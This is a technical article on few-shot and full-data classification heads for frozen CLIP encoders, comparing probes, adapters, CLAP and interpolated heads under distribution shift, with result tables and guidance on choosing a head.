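| Method | Formula | What limits the departure |
|---|---|---|
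| Text-weight initialisation | $w_k = t_k$ before the first step | Few or small steps |
| Distance penalty | $L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\sum_k\lVert w_k - t_k\rVert^2$ | λ |
| TaskRes | $w_k = t_k + \alpha r_k$ | α |
| Tip-Adapter | $s_k = z^\top t_k/\tau + \alpha\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} e^{-\beta(1-z^\top z_i)}$ | α and β |
| CLIP-Adapter | $z' = z + \alpha f(z)$, scored with $t_k$ | α |
| Interpolated head | $w_k = (1-\alpha)\,t_k + \alpha\,w_k^{\text{probe}}$ | α |

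TaskRes fits a residual r_k for each class, starting from zero, and adds αr_k to the text column to get w_k. With plain gradient descent and α below 1, this is equivalent to fitting w_k directly from the text column with shorter steps. The gradient for r_k is α times the gradient for w_k, and the change in r_k is multiplied by α again when it is added to w_k, so α = 0.5 makes each step a quarter as long. In tests by Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues with ResNet-50 and 16 images per class, TaskRes averaged 74.38% over 11 datasets and a probe started from the text columns averaged 74.37%, which supports the equivalence. α therefore only affects how far W moves before training stops, and doesn't hold it near the text columns.

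Tip-Adapter stores the feature vector z_i of every labelled image and adds to each class's score according to how similar the new image is to that class's stored images. It measures similarity with an exponential that equals 1 for identical images and falls as the images become less alike, faster if β is large. The basic version needs no training. A second version fits the stored vectors too, which for ImageNet with 16 images per class adds up to 8.2 million parameters, 16 times as many as a probe.

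CLIP-Adapter keeps the text columns fixed and uses a small two-layer network f to adjust the image features. This network comes after the frozen encoder, unlike the extra vectors in UPT or MaPLe, so it can count as part of the head.

### How CLAP sets its penalties

A single λ treats all classes alike, although the text classifier may be excellent on one class and hopeless on another. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose CLAP (CLass-Adaptive linear Probe), which gives each class its own penalty:

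$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\lVert w_k - t_k\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} p_k^{\text{text}}(z_i)$$

Here n_k is the number of labelled images of class k, and p_k^text is the text classifier's probability for that class. If the text classifier gives images of one class an average probability of 0.9 and images of another 0.1, the penalty for moving a column away from its text column is weighted nine times as heavily for the first class as for the second. CLAP sets the penalties from the same labelled images it uses for fitting, so it needs no validation set.

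The rule comes from the augmented Lagrangian method, which treats w_k = t_k as a constraint and alternates between fitting W and updating the penalties. CLAP performs only the first penalty update, when w_k still equals t_k. The update leaves the penalty unchanged at that point, so using the average probability is a sensible design choice rather than a result of the theory. With 4 images per class, repeating the update in every pass lowered average accuracy over the 11 datasets from 69.13% to 63.83%, below the 67.98% of a probe with no penalty.

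The class-wise penalties help when there are enough images to estimate them. With 2 images per class, giving every class the average penalty worked slightly better, but with 4 or more, the class-wise penalties worked best.

### Results with 16 images per class

In the published comparison on ViT-B/16, the zero-shot classifier has 68.71% accuracy on ImageNet and averages 57.17% on the four shifted sets. Compared with that average, a randomly initialised probe scores 16.8 points lower, a probe started from the text columns scores 3.5 points lower, and CLAP scores 2.9 points higher.

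That row appears to combine two text classifiers. Its ImageNet accuracy matches the selected-template ensemble's 68.74%, but its four shifted accuracies are within 0.1 points of the single template's, which scores 66.73% on ImageNet. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues list the same eight templates for all five datasets, so the shifted figures probably come from another source. CLAP scores 6.7 points higher than the single template on ImageNet and 2.9 points higher on the shifted average. The next table uses the 80-template ensemble throughout and adds a 16-shot interpolated head from Wortsman and colleagues.

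| Head, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four shifted sets | Change in that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 templates | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 77.7 | 59.4 | |
| Probe, random start | 63.0 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 40.4 | −19.0 |
| Tip-Adapter, no training | 53.8 | 45.7 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 55.3 | 41.6 | −17.9 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 68.5 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 64.6 | 50.7 | −8.7 |
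| Probe, text start | 69.7 | 60.4 | 41.6 | 41.9 | 70.6 | 53.7 | −5.8 |
| TaskRes, enhanced | 70.8 | 62.2 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 71.6 | 55.4 | −4.1 |
| CLAP | 73.4 | 65.0 | 48.4 | 49.5 | 77.3 | 60.0 | +0.6 |
| Interpolated head, α = 0.5 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 77.6 | 60.4 | +1.0 |

CLAP's gain on the shifted average shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.6, and the remaining gain comes entirely from ImageNetV2. On the other three sets, CLAP is within half a point of the ensemble. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 falls from 6.4 points to 4.0, because its accuracy rises by 5.0 points on ImageNet and only 3.1 on ImageNetV2. CLAP still beats CoOp by 1.7 points on ImageNet with the same number of labels, without losing accuracy on sketches or renditions.

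The interpolated head does about as well as CLAP. The comparison slightly favours the interpolated head, because Wortsman and colleagues chose their probe's settings by its ImageNet accuracy, while CLAP used one fixed configuration for all datasets.

In the CoOp paper, an ordinary 16-shot probe on the same encoder averaged 46.3% on the shifted sets, 6 points higher than the randomly initialised probe here. So part of the 19-point loss probably comes from the fitting procedure rather than the lack of text weights.

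Starting the probe from the text columns clearly helps, but it doesn't keep the probe close to them during training. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that the text-started probe's test accuracy usually peaked before the probe had finished fitting the labelled images. More labels can also move the probe further from the text columns.

| Images per class | Text-started probe, ImageNet | Text-started probe, shifted average | CLAP, ImageNet | CLAP, shifted average |
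|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.5 | 54.2 | 71.8 | 59.2 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 53.7 | 73.4 | 60.0 |
| 32 | 71.5 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 60.6 |

As the text-started probe gains accuracy on ImageNet, its average accuracy on the shifted test sets falls. Part of the drop comes from a surprisingly low ImageNetV2 result at 32 images per class, but accuracy on each of the other three sets also falls at every step. CLAP improves on both measures. These experiments stop at 32 images per class, so they don't establish that CLAP would prevent the accuracy losses of a probe fitted to all of ImageNet.

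### Temperature, normalisation and the starting point

The text-started probe differs from an ordinary one in its initial weights and in three other ways. It divides scores by CLIP's temperature, rescales every column to length 1 after each step, and trains on 20 randomly cropped, zoomed or flipped views of each labelled image. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues removed these features one at a time. The figures are averages over the 11 datasets with ResNet-50.

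| Version | 1 image per class | 2 images | 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.3 | 64.9 | 68.0 |
| No altered views | 57.7 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| No temperature | 58.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| No rescaling to length 1 | 48.7 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Random start | 30.4 | 41.9 | 51.7 |

The starting point matters most, but its effect halves between 1 and 4 images per class, while the temperature becomes more important. When images and columns both have length 1, scores without a temperature lie between −1 and 1. Even if the right class scored 1 and the other 999 ImageNet classes scored −1, the softmax would give the right class a probability of only 0.7%. The loss therefore still produces large gradients on images that the head already classifies correctly, and extra labels can't bring much improvement. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.01 removes this limit.

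These accuracies are all for test images like the training images. They explain why earlier few-shot probes looked so weak, but they don't measure how much each feature contributes to robustness.

### Settings chosen on test data

The original adapter papers reported much better results than these. CLIP-Adapter reports the best result from several values of α on each dataset. Tip-Adapter's released code tunes α and β on the test images for ImageNet and on a large validation set for other datasets. The search range also varies by dataset, with α running from 1.17 to 7 for ImageNet and from 10 to 50 for a flower dataset.

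Luck can inflate the accuracy of settings chosen this way, as it can with prompt templates, but the effect on ImageNet is small. By the same statistical bound, picking the best of 15 settings on 50,000 images inflates accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

Knowing how far to depart from the text classifier on each dataset gives a larger advantage. A large departure helps with classifying flowers and a small one with classifying pets, but a user with a few labelled images can't easily tell which a dataset needs. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues applied the best settings for one dataset to another, adapters did worse than the probe that starts from the text classifier, by as much as 21%.

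For CLIP-Adapter with ResNet-50 and 16 images per class, for example, *Beyond Graph Model* (2025) lists the usual figures of 63.59% on ImageNet, 55.69% on ImageNetV2 and 35.68% on ImageNet-Sketch. With fixed settings, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues got 59.02%, 48.15% and 14.63%. Inflation explains only part of that gap. They trained every method with the optimiser and learning-rate schedule of their own probe, which may suit CLIP-Adapter badly. The same caution applies to Tip-Adapter's very poor results in the table above, where α and β both equal 1.

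The problem is greatest when labels are scarce. Li, Wang and colleagues (*The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, 2026) tested a method that adds text scores to those from Gaussian discriminant analysis. Given 2 images per class, it averaged 70.2% with a mixing weight tuned on extra labelled images and 57.8% with a fixed weight. Given 16 images per class, the difference was 0.3 points.

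Test-set tuning still occurs. *LAMP* (2026), a training-free method that mixes predictors from several layers, follows Tip-Adapter's code in using the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images to choose its settings and to measure accuracy. *LE-GDA* instead measures accuracy on 40,000 images not used for tuning.

Another option is to average over several settings instead of picking one. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) trains several CLIP-Adapters and averages them. An average of two-layer networks is itself a wider two-layer network, so the result can run as one adapter. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) averages the scores from many hyperparameter settings, though according to the paper there is no general proof that this performs as well as the best single setting.

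### Averaging two finished heads

Wortsman and colleagues use all of ImageNet's labels, so their results bear directly on the losses that remain when labels are plentiful. They fit a linear probe, then average its weights with the text classifier's. Write T for the text classifier's matrix and W for the probe's. Since scores are linear in the weights,

$$z^\top\big[(1-\alpha)T + \alpha W\big] = (1-\alpha)\,z^\top T + \alpha\,z^\top W$$

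Averaging the weights is therefore the same as averaging the two heads' scores, and the combined head takes no more compute to run than either one. The two averages are the same only if both heads use the same features, as they do here. Averaging the softmax probabilities is a different operation, but it worked about equally well.

The value of α has a clear meaning only if the scale of the scores is fixed. Wortsman and colleagues multiply the text columns by CLIP's temperature factor, 1/τ, before averaging. Halving the text columns would make α = 0.5 give the same predictions as α = 0.67 did before.

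These are the results for ViT-L/14@336px.

| α | ImageNet | V2 | R | ObjectNet | Sketch | A | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (text classifier) | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| 0.25 | 80.8 | 74.1 | 89.7 | 70.5 | 62.6 | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| 0.5 | 83.7 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 70.7 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| 0.8 | 85.3 | 76.9 | 87.9 | 69.3 | 61.4 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
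| 1 (probe) | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 67.2 | 58.7 | 76.1 | 72.6 |

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the interpolated head is more accurate than both the text classifier and the probe on all five shifted sets, and it keeps 7.1 points of the probe's 8.6-point gain on ImageNet. At α = 0.8, it is at least as accurate as the probe on every dataset and less accurate than the text classifier only on ImageNet-R. Interpolation still lowers effective robustness relative to the text classifier, but with very little loss of accuracy. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness is 5.8 points for the text classifier, 2.8 for the interpolated head at α = 0.5, and 0.3 for the probe.

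With ViT-B/16, weighting the text classifier and the probe equally gives 78.2% on ImageNet and an average of 61.0% on the shifted datasets. The text classifier alone gets 68.4% and 58.4%, and the probe alone gets 79.9% and 57.2%. The equally weighted combination scores lower than the text classifier only on ImageNet-R, by 0.4 points.

Wortsman and colleagues also tried keeping the probe close to the text classifier during training. One version penalised the probe's squared distance from the text columns, and another used distillation, which trains the probe to match the text classifier's probabilities as well as the labels. The penalty usually did slightly worse than distillation, and no alternative clearly beat averaging.

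This is a little surprising, because a penalty can treat directions differently. Near the probe's solution w*, the loss along a direction with curvature h is roughly ½h(w − w*)². Adding ½λ(w − t)² moves the best weight to

$$w = \frac{h\,w^* + \lambda\,t}{h+\lambda}$$

In directions where photographs vary a lot, h tends to be large and the resulting weight is close to the probe's. In directions where they hardly vary, it stays close to the text classifier's. This should give an advantage over the interpolated head, which mixes the two in the same proportion in every direction, if the probe goes wrong mainly along low-variance directions. These experiments showed no such advantage, which is modest evidence against that explanation of the full-data probe's losses.

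Interpolation gives even better results with a fine-tuned encoder, though it then changes the features as well as the head. The same model reaches 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted average. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) still uses this version.

### Why the average can beat both heads

In the earlier two-feature example, averaging the text classifier's weights (1, 0.5) with the probe's (2, 4) gives (1.5, 2.25). This averaged head would get 91.9% on photographs, almost the probe's 92.1%. On sketches whose texture is unrelated to class, it would get 78.8%, between the probe's 76.0% and the text classifier's 83.4%. The example explains how averaging can give a good compromise, but not how it can beat both heads on sketches. For that, the probe must correctly classify some sketches that the text classifier gets wrong, and when only one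 of the two is right, the averaged head must usually give the same answer as that one.

Wortsman and colleagues checked for such differences by counting the images that only one of the two heads classifies correctly. The text classifier and the probe differed in this way more often than two probes fitted to separate halves of ImageNet did, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets.

At α = 0.5, the head with the larger margin decides most disagreements. In the earlier example with dogs, cats and cars, the text classifier put dog 2.4 points ahead of cat, and the probe put cat 0.16 ahead of dog. The average puts dog ahead by 1.12.

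Wortsman and colleagues measured each head's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. The probe's average margin was larger on ImageNet, but the text classifier's was larger under distribution shift. When the two heads disagreed, the interpolated head's prediction matched the probe's more often on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and the text classifier's more often on the other shifted sets. So the interpolated head relies more on the text classifier when images look less like ImageNet, although its input doesn't include which dataset an image comes from.

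Multiplying one head's weights by a constant would change which head has the larger margin on any one dataset. It couldn't produce the change from ImageNet to the shifted sets, because the same constant applies to both.

The text classifier can also help a network unrelated to CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues averaged its scores with those of a Noisy Student model that had 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 62.3% on the shifted average. Accuracy under shift rose to 75.9%, higher than either model alone, while ImageNet accuracy fell slightly to 86.2%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the two models making different mistakes, and does not depend on a shared encoder.

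### Choosing the mixing weight without shifted data

As with the probe's penalty strength, tuning α on sketches would spoil the comparison. Choosing the α with the highest ImageNet accuracy is legitimate but gives up accuracy under shift. For ViT-B/16, it selects α = 0.9, which has a shifted average of 58.3%, no better than the text classifier's. ImageNet accuracy is nearly flat at high α, so a much smaller α lowers it only slightly and raises the shifted average by more.

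Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the test images. A user who wants to limit the loss on ImageNet can instead do the following:

1. Set aside some ImageNet training images and fit the probe to the rest.
2. Compute both heads' scores on the images set aside.
3. Average the scores for α = 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and measure accuracy each time.
4. Decide in advance how much accuracy to give up, such as 1 point, and take the smallest α that stays within that distance of the probe.
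5. Build the interpolated head with that α and test it on the shifted sets once.

Step 3 takes almost no time because trying different values of α requires no new training. The published curves allow a rough check of the rule, using validation accuracy in place of accuracy on held-out images.

| Encoder | Selected α | ImageNet, probe | ImageNet, selected α | Shifted average, selected α | Best shifted average at any α | Shifted average, text or original head |
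|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 0.60 | 85.2 | 84.4 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 73.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.60 | 79.9 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 61.1 | 58.4 |
| ALIGN | 0.55 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| ViT-H/14 trained on JFT | 0.70 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 65.3 |

For all four encoders, the rule comes within 0.6 points of the best shifted average. Setting α = 0.5 comes within 0.1 points but loses 1.4 to 2.5 points on ImageNet. The 1-point allowance is a judgement about how much ImageNet accuracy matters, and it cannot be determined from ImageNet data.

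With few labels, there may be no images to spare for a validation set. Li and colleagues study a related head that takes a weighted average of each text column and the mean feature vector of that class's labelled images, with weight λ on the image mean. They choose λ by leaving out one labelled image at a time, recomputing its class mean without it, and counting how many left-out images are classified correctly. Averaged over ten datasets, the accuracy was within 0.8 points of that obtained by choosing λ on the test labels.

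They also tested a formula that sets λ to minimise the squared error in estimating each class's mean image vector. It gave a λ of about 0.96 on average, when the most accurate value was about 0.33, and this lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. The formula counts the whole distance between text and image vectors as error in the text columns, but 78% of the squared distance was a shift common to all classes, which has little effect on which class scores highest.

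Even with the best λ, this head scored 72.2% on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, compared with 74.8% for CLAP. A class mean doesn't capture how features vary within each class, but a fitted probe does. An interpolated head combines the text classifier with a fitted probe, so this result isn't evidence against interpolation in general. With a SigLIP 2 encoder, CLAP also outscored the head with the best λ, by 1.3 points on average. The ten datasets don't include the shifted versions of ImageNet.

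Other methods avoid labelled validation images in different ways. *Project and Mix* (2026) sets its mixing coefficient from the number of labelled images per class. *SVL-Adapter* (2022) gives CLIP's predictions a weight equal to their average confidence on the unlabelled test images. This weight can respond to a shift, but computing it requires a batch of images from the new source, and it is highest where CLIP is most confident, even if CLIP's predictions are wrong.

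## Where the ImageNet pattern weakens or reverses

Keeping a trained head close to the text classifier helps only if the text classifier is accurate. It is accurate on ImageNet and its variants because CLIP's training pairs cover those objects and styles well. On wildlife, satellite and medical images, the text classifier can be so inaccurate that a head fitted to labelled images beats it even under distribution shift.

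### Weak text classifiers

WILDS is a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice. Its iWildCam dataset has photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, and the shifted test images come from new cameras. The task in FMoW is to identify the type of building or land use in a satellite image. Its shifted images come from a different period, and the usual score is accuracy in the world region where accuracy is lowest. The task in Camelyon17 is to detect tumours in tissue slides, and the shifted slides come from a new hospital.

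Wortsman and colleagues measured 28.0% accuracy for a CLIP text classifier on familiar FMoW images and 23.8% in the worst region of the shifted set. On iWildCam, its macro F1, a measure that penalises missed animals and false alarms and gives every species equal weight, was about 15% on both test sets. Text classifiers can also fail without any shift. Radford and colleagues measured 88% accuracy for a CLIP text classifier on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which is lower than the accuracy of logistic regression on the raw pixels, and found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data.

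Testing whether a trained head does better requires fitting it on the same encoder. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), fitting linear heads on a frozen ViT-B/16 with three amounts of data per dataset. They used 1, 5 and about 13 images per class for ImageNet, 1,370 to 25,931 images in total for iWildCam, and 1,500 to 15,000 per class for Camelyon17. The table gives averages over the three amounts. The ImageNet shift result is the average of the usual five sets, and the other two rows show average accuracy per class.

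| Dataset | Text classifier, reference | Trained head, reference | Text classifier, shifted | Trained head, shifted | Change under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.9 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 27.5 | −29.9 |
| iWildCam | 9.7 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 19.1 | +2.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 50.5 | 84.9 | 51.6 | 77.3 | +25.8 |

On Camelyon17, the text classifier does no better than chance, while the trained head gets 77.3% at the new hospital. The features therefore contain much information about tumours that the text classifier does not use. On iWildCam, the trained head beats the text classifier by 14.1 points on cameras seen in training but by only 2.3 on new ones, so most of its gain does not transfer, much as on ImageNet. The trained head's large loss in the ImageNet row comes mainly from having so few labels, since it is also 17 points behind on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

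Choosing a classifier by effective robustness would be a mistake on iWildCam. Singh and colleagues fitted a separate baseline trend for each dataset, and the text classifier's effective robustness relative to the iWildCam trend is 8.5 points. But its accuracy under distribution shift is 23.2 points below that of their reference network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on all the wildlife images. On Camelyon17, the trend explains only half of the variance (R² = 0.50), so only raw accuracy is a sensible way to compare classifiers.

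If the text classifier is useless, there is also less reason to choose CLIP's encoder. The same experiment included DINO, an encoder of the same size trained on ImageNet photographs without labels or captions. A linear head on DINO got 84.3% on the shifted Camelyon17 images, 7 points more than a linear head on CLIP, and 19.8% on iWildCam.

Miller and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP for FMoW, a satellite image dataset, and found them close to the baseline trend for ordinary networks. CLIP's probes on CIFAR-10 deviated from the trend. They suggest that CLIP's web images include many more of CIFAR-10's everyday objects than of FMoW's satellite views. If so, CLIP has little robustness on FMoW for probe training to reduce.

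Fine-tuning the encoder as well as the head produces larger gains on these datasets. Wortsman and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 23.8% to 46.0%, and macro F1 on new iWildCam cameras from 15.5% to 39.9%. Averaging the fine-tuned and original networks equally raised these scores further, to 49.5% and 46.1%. These gains can't be attributed to the head alone, because fine-tuning also changed the features.

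The fine-tuning results suggest how much weight to give a weak text classifier in a mixture. With ViT-B/16, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that the best weight on the fine-tuned network was 0.8 for iWildCam and 0.9 for FMoW. On Camelyon17, Singh and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves out the original network. An interpolated head probably needs a similar adjustment, although these experiments didn't test one.

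A text classifier can also be strong on most of a benchmark and weak on one part of it. DomainNet has images of the same classes in six styles. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the text classifier for ViT-L/14 gets 86.0% on photographs, 71.2% on sketches and 21.8% on quick doodles. The paper's adaptation method raises the doodle figure only to 24.0%.

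### New surroundings

Learned prompts outperform the text classifier on DOSCO-2k, a set of benchmarks that change an object's surroundings. Zhou and colleagues fitted CoOp and CoCoOp to 1,600 images per benchmark, used 400 more to choose when to stop training, and tested them in unseen contexts. With ViT-B/16, both averaged about 6 points higher than the text classifier.

The result holds across encoders. The learned prompt scores higher than the text classifier in 55 of 56 comparisons, which cover two methods, four encoders and seven benchmarks. The exception is CoOp with ResNet-50, which scores 0.2 points lower than the text classifier on pets.

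CoOp's gain with ViT-B/16 tends to be larger where the text classifier has more room to improve. The gain is 12.1 points on human actions, where the text classifier scores 66.1%, 8.0 on aircraft models, where it scores 24.4%, and 7.5 on car models, where it scores 64.9%. On a benchmark of common objects, where the text classifier scores 92.6%, the gain is 2.1 points. The type of shift probably matters too. A new background changes a photograph less than redrawing it as a cartoon does, so more of what a prompt learns from the training photographs should still apply when only the background changes.

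### Zero-shot models that are not robust

A text classifier's robustness depends on the model that produces it. Fang and colleagues trained CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with their original titles, descriptions and tags from the web. These models classify images from prompts, as OpenAI's do, but Crabbé and colleagues found that they have no effective robustness and typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. Using prompts instead of fitting a classifier to class labels is therefore not enough to make it robust.

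Crabbé and colleagues also looked for differences in the encoders' features. For each image's feature vector h, with d components, they computed the kurtosis, which measures how far a few components stand out from the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis}(h)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}\right)^4$$

Here μ(h) and σ(h) are the mean and standard deviation of the components. Normally distributed components give a kurtosis of about 3. If one of 512 components is 20 times the standard deviation of the others, the kurtosis rises to roughly 100.

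Most of the robust CLIP encoders had a kurtosis far above 3, while the ImageNet-Captions encoders and ordinary ImageNet networks had values near 3. Fine-tuning a robust encoder on ImageNet lowered both its kurtosis and its robustness. High kurtosis is therefore a promising sign of robustness, and it can be measured without labels or shifted images. It can't help choose between two heads on the same encoder, because both receive the same features. The number of distinct visual concepts in the features was a less reliable sign, because the ImageNet-Captions encoders also had many.

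The images in the training set also matter. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sort images by style. Using these classifiers, they found that renditions make up at least 7.9% (16 million) of a deduplicated LAION set of 200 million images, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

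CLIP trained on 57 million natural images from LAION did much worse on renditions, such as drawings and paintings, than CLIP trained on the usual mixture. An earlier experiment had removed only the training images that closely resembled the test sets, and CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch thus depend heavily on training with images in those styles, even if the training data doesn't include the test images.

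There is a limit to what any head can recover from features that lack the relevant information. Let Q be the distribution of shifted images. For any head h on a frozen encoder,

$$\text{accuracy}_Q(h)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\Big[\max_k\,Q(y=k\mid z)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of a head that always picks the most probable class for each feature vector. If half of the sketches have vectors that fit two classes equally well, no head can exceed 75% accuracy, whether its weights come from prompts or labels.

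The experiments with non-robust CLIP models don't show how close those models are to this limit. Their text encoders also learned only from captions of ordinary photographs, so poor text columns could cause some of the errors. Fitting a probe to half of the sketches and testing it on the other half would help separate the two explanations. High accuracy would mean that the features were adequate and the text columns caused the errors.

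### Corrupted images and printed words

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to the validation images at five strengths. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP's text classifiers with standard ImageNet networks of the same architecture. They also searched automatically for better prompts, starting from "A photo of a" and swapping in words that reduced the loss on ImageNet's training images. Because this search uses labels, the resulting classifier counts as a trained head.

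| Architecture | Standard network, ImageNet | Standard network, ImageNet-C | Text classifier, ImageNet | Text classifier, ImageNet-C | Searched prompts, ImageNet | Searched prompts, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.2 | 59.9 | 26.7 | 61.8 | 27.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 44.1 | 62.3 | 32.1 | 63.8 | 32.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 50.8 | 63.4 | 40.3 | 65.2 | 41.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 60.1 | 68.4 | 43.9 | 69.5 | 44.2 |

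The text classifiers are 10 to 16 points less accurate than the standard networks on corrupted images, but most of that gap already exists on clean images. With ViT-B/16, corruption lowers the standard network's accuracy by 24.1 points and the text classifier's by 24.6. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the two groups' effective robustness as comparable. CLIP does not have the large lead here that it has on ImageNet-R, where its ViT-B/16 scores 77.8% against 50.9%.

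These comparisons change both the encoder and the head, but the searched prompts use the same encoder as the text classifier. On ImageNet-C, the search improved accuracy on four of six CLIP encoders, by up to 0.8 points. On ImageNet-R, it reduced accuracy on all six, by up to 1.3 points. Whether fitting to ImageNet labels reduces accuracy seems to depend on the shift, although both effects are small.

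Printed words are a more serious weakness. When Wang and colleagues wrote a randomly chosen wrong class name in eight places on each validation image, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 45.6% for CLIP's ViT-B/16 text classifier and from 84.2% to 80.1% for the standard network. The searched prompts barely helped, reaching 46.0%. The problem may come partly from the text columns, since Dreyer and colleagues found linear classifiers much less prone than text classifiers to errors caused by writing in the image.

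### Detecting unfamiliar classes

Every head so far assigns each image to one of its K classes, even if the image belongs to none of them. A system can instead reject images on which the head has low confidence. The usual measure of how well this works is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image from the K classes gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen image from outside them, which is 50% for random guessing.

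*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) tested a text classifier and a linear probe on the same ViT-B/16 encoder. For satellite images and textures, the unfamiliar images came from held-out classes. For ImageNet, they came from NINCO, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's classes. In the last row, the familiar images also include ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C.

| Familiar images | Accuracy, text classifier | Accuracy, probe | AUROC, text classifier | AUROC, probe |
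|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 70.1 | 99.6 | 72.5 | 96.3 |
| Textures | 55.8 | 83.7 | 59.6 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet | 67.0 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet with shifted versions | 59.2 | 61.9 | 66.2 | 60.4 |

The probe is far better at both tasks on satellite images and textures. When the shifted versions of ImageNet are added, it still classifies slightly more images correctly but is the worse detector, probably because it has low confidence on familiar objects in unusual styles and so mistakes a painting of a known object for an unknown object. This agrees with the earlier finding that the text classifier has larger margins under shift.

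COOkeD averages the probabilities of the text classifier, the probe and a separately trained ResNet-18. On the mixed ImageNet set, it reaches 64.7% accuracy and 68.1% AUROC, higher than any of its three members. On satellite images and textures, adding the weaker members lowers AUROC to 2 to 3 points below that of the probe alone.

A weak text classifier is not always a weak detector of unfamiliar classes, so detection has to be measured separately from accuracy. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that few-shot training greatly improved CLIP's accuracy on iWildCam, but that zero-shot methods were better at detection.

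### Choosing a head

These results suggest taking the following measurements before choosing:

1. Collect labelled images from the new conditions. If that is impossible, hold out whole cameras, hospitals or regions from the training data as a substitute. If exactly one of two heads is right on 12% of the images, about 500 images measure the difference between them to within ±3 points.
2. Build a text classifier with clear class names and several templates. Measure its accuracy on reference and shifted images, and compare it with chance.
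3. Fit a linear probe to the reference labels, average it with the text classifier to get an interpolated head, and test both on the same images.
4. Fit another probe to part of the shifted images and test it on the rest. This gives a rough idea of what the features allow, provided there are at least several images per class.

Tuning and testing should use different shifted images. The standard WILDS protocol, which *Feature contamination* (2024) follows for its linear probes on iWildCam, provides separate shifted images for choosing between versions of a model. A user with images from ten cameras not used in training could tune on five cameras and test on the other five.

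The choice should then rest on raw shifted accuracy, because effective robustness can favour a head that is wrong most of the time.

| Result on shifted images | Choice |
|---|---|
| The text classifier beats the probe | The interpolated head if it does at least as well, otherwise the text classifier |
| The probe wins, but the text classifier is well above chance | The interpolated head with more weight on the probe, or the probe alone |
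| The text classifier is near chance | The probe alone, after trying other encoders |
| Both are poor, but a probe fitted to shifted images is good | A probe fitted to more labels from the new conditions |
| Even the probe fitted to shifted images is poor | Another encoder, or fine-tuning this one |

If unfamiliar classes are likely to appear, AUROC on shifted images should count as well, and a different head may score best on it. Wrong training labels can also shrink a probe's lead. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fitted a probe to CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 everyday classes. With about 40% of the training labels wrong, the probe's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.2%, which cut its lead over the text classifier (66.5%) by about two thirds.

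Without labelled images from the new conditions, the choice depends on reference accuracy and the likely shift. If the text classifier's accuracy is within about 12 points of the probe's, as on ImageNet, and the new images differ mainly in style, the evidence best supports an interpolated head with equal weights. If the text classifier is near chance on the reference images, it will probably not do much better on shifted ones, so the probe is the safer choice.
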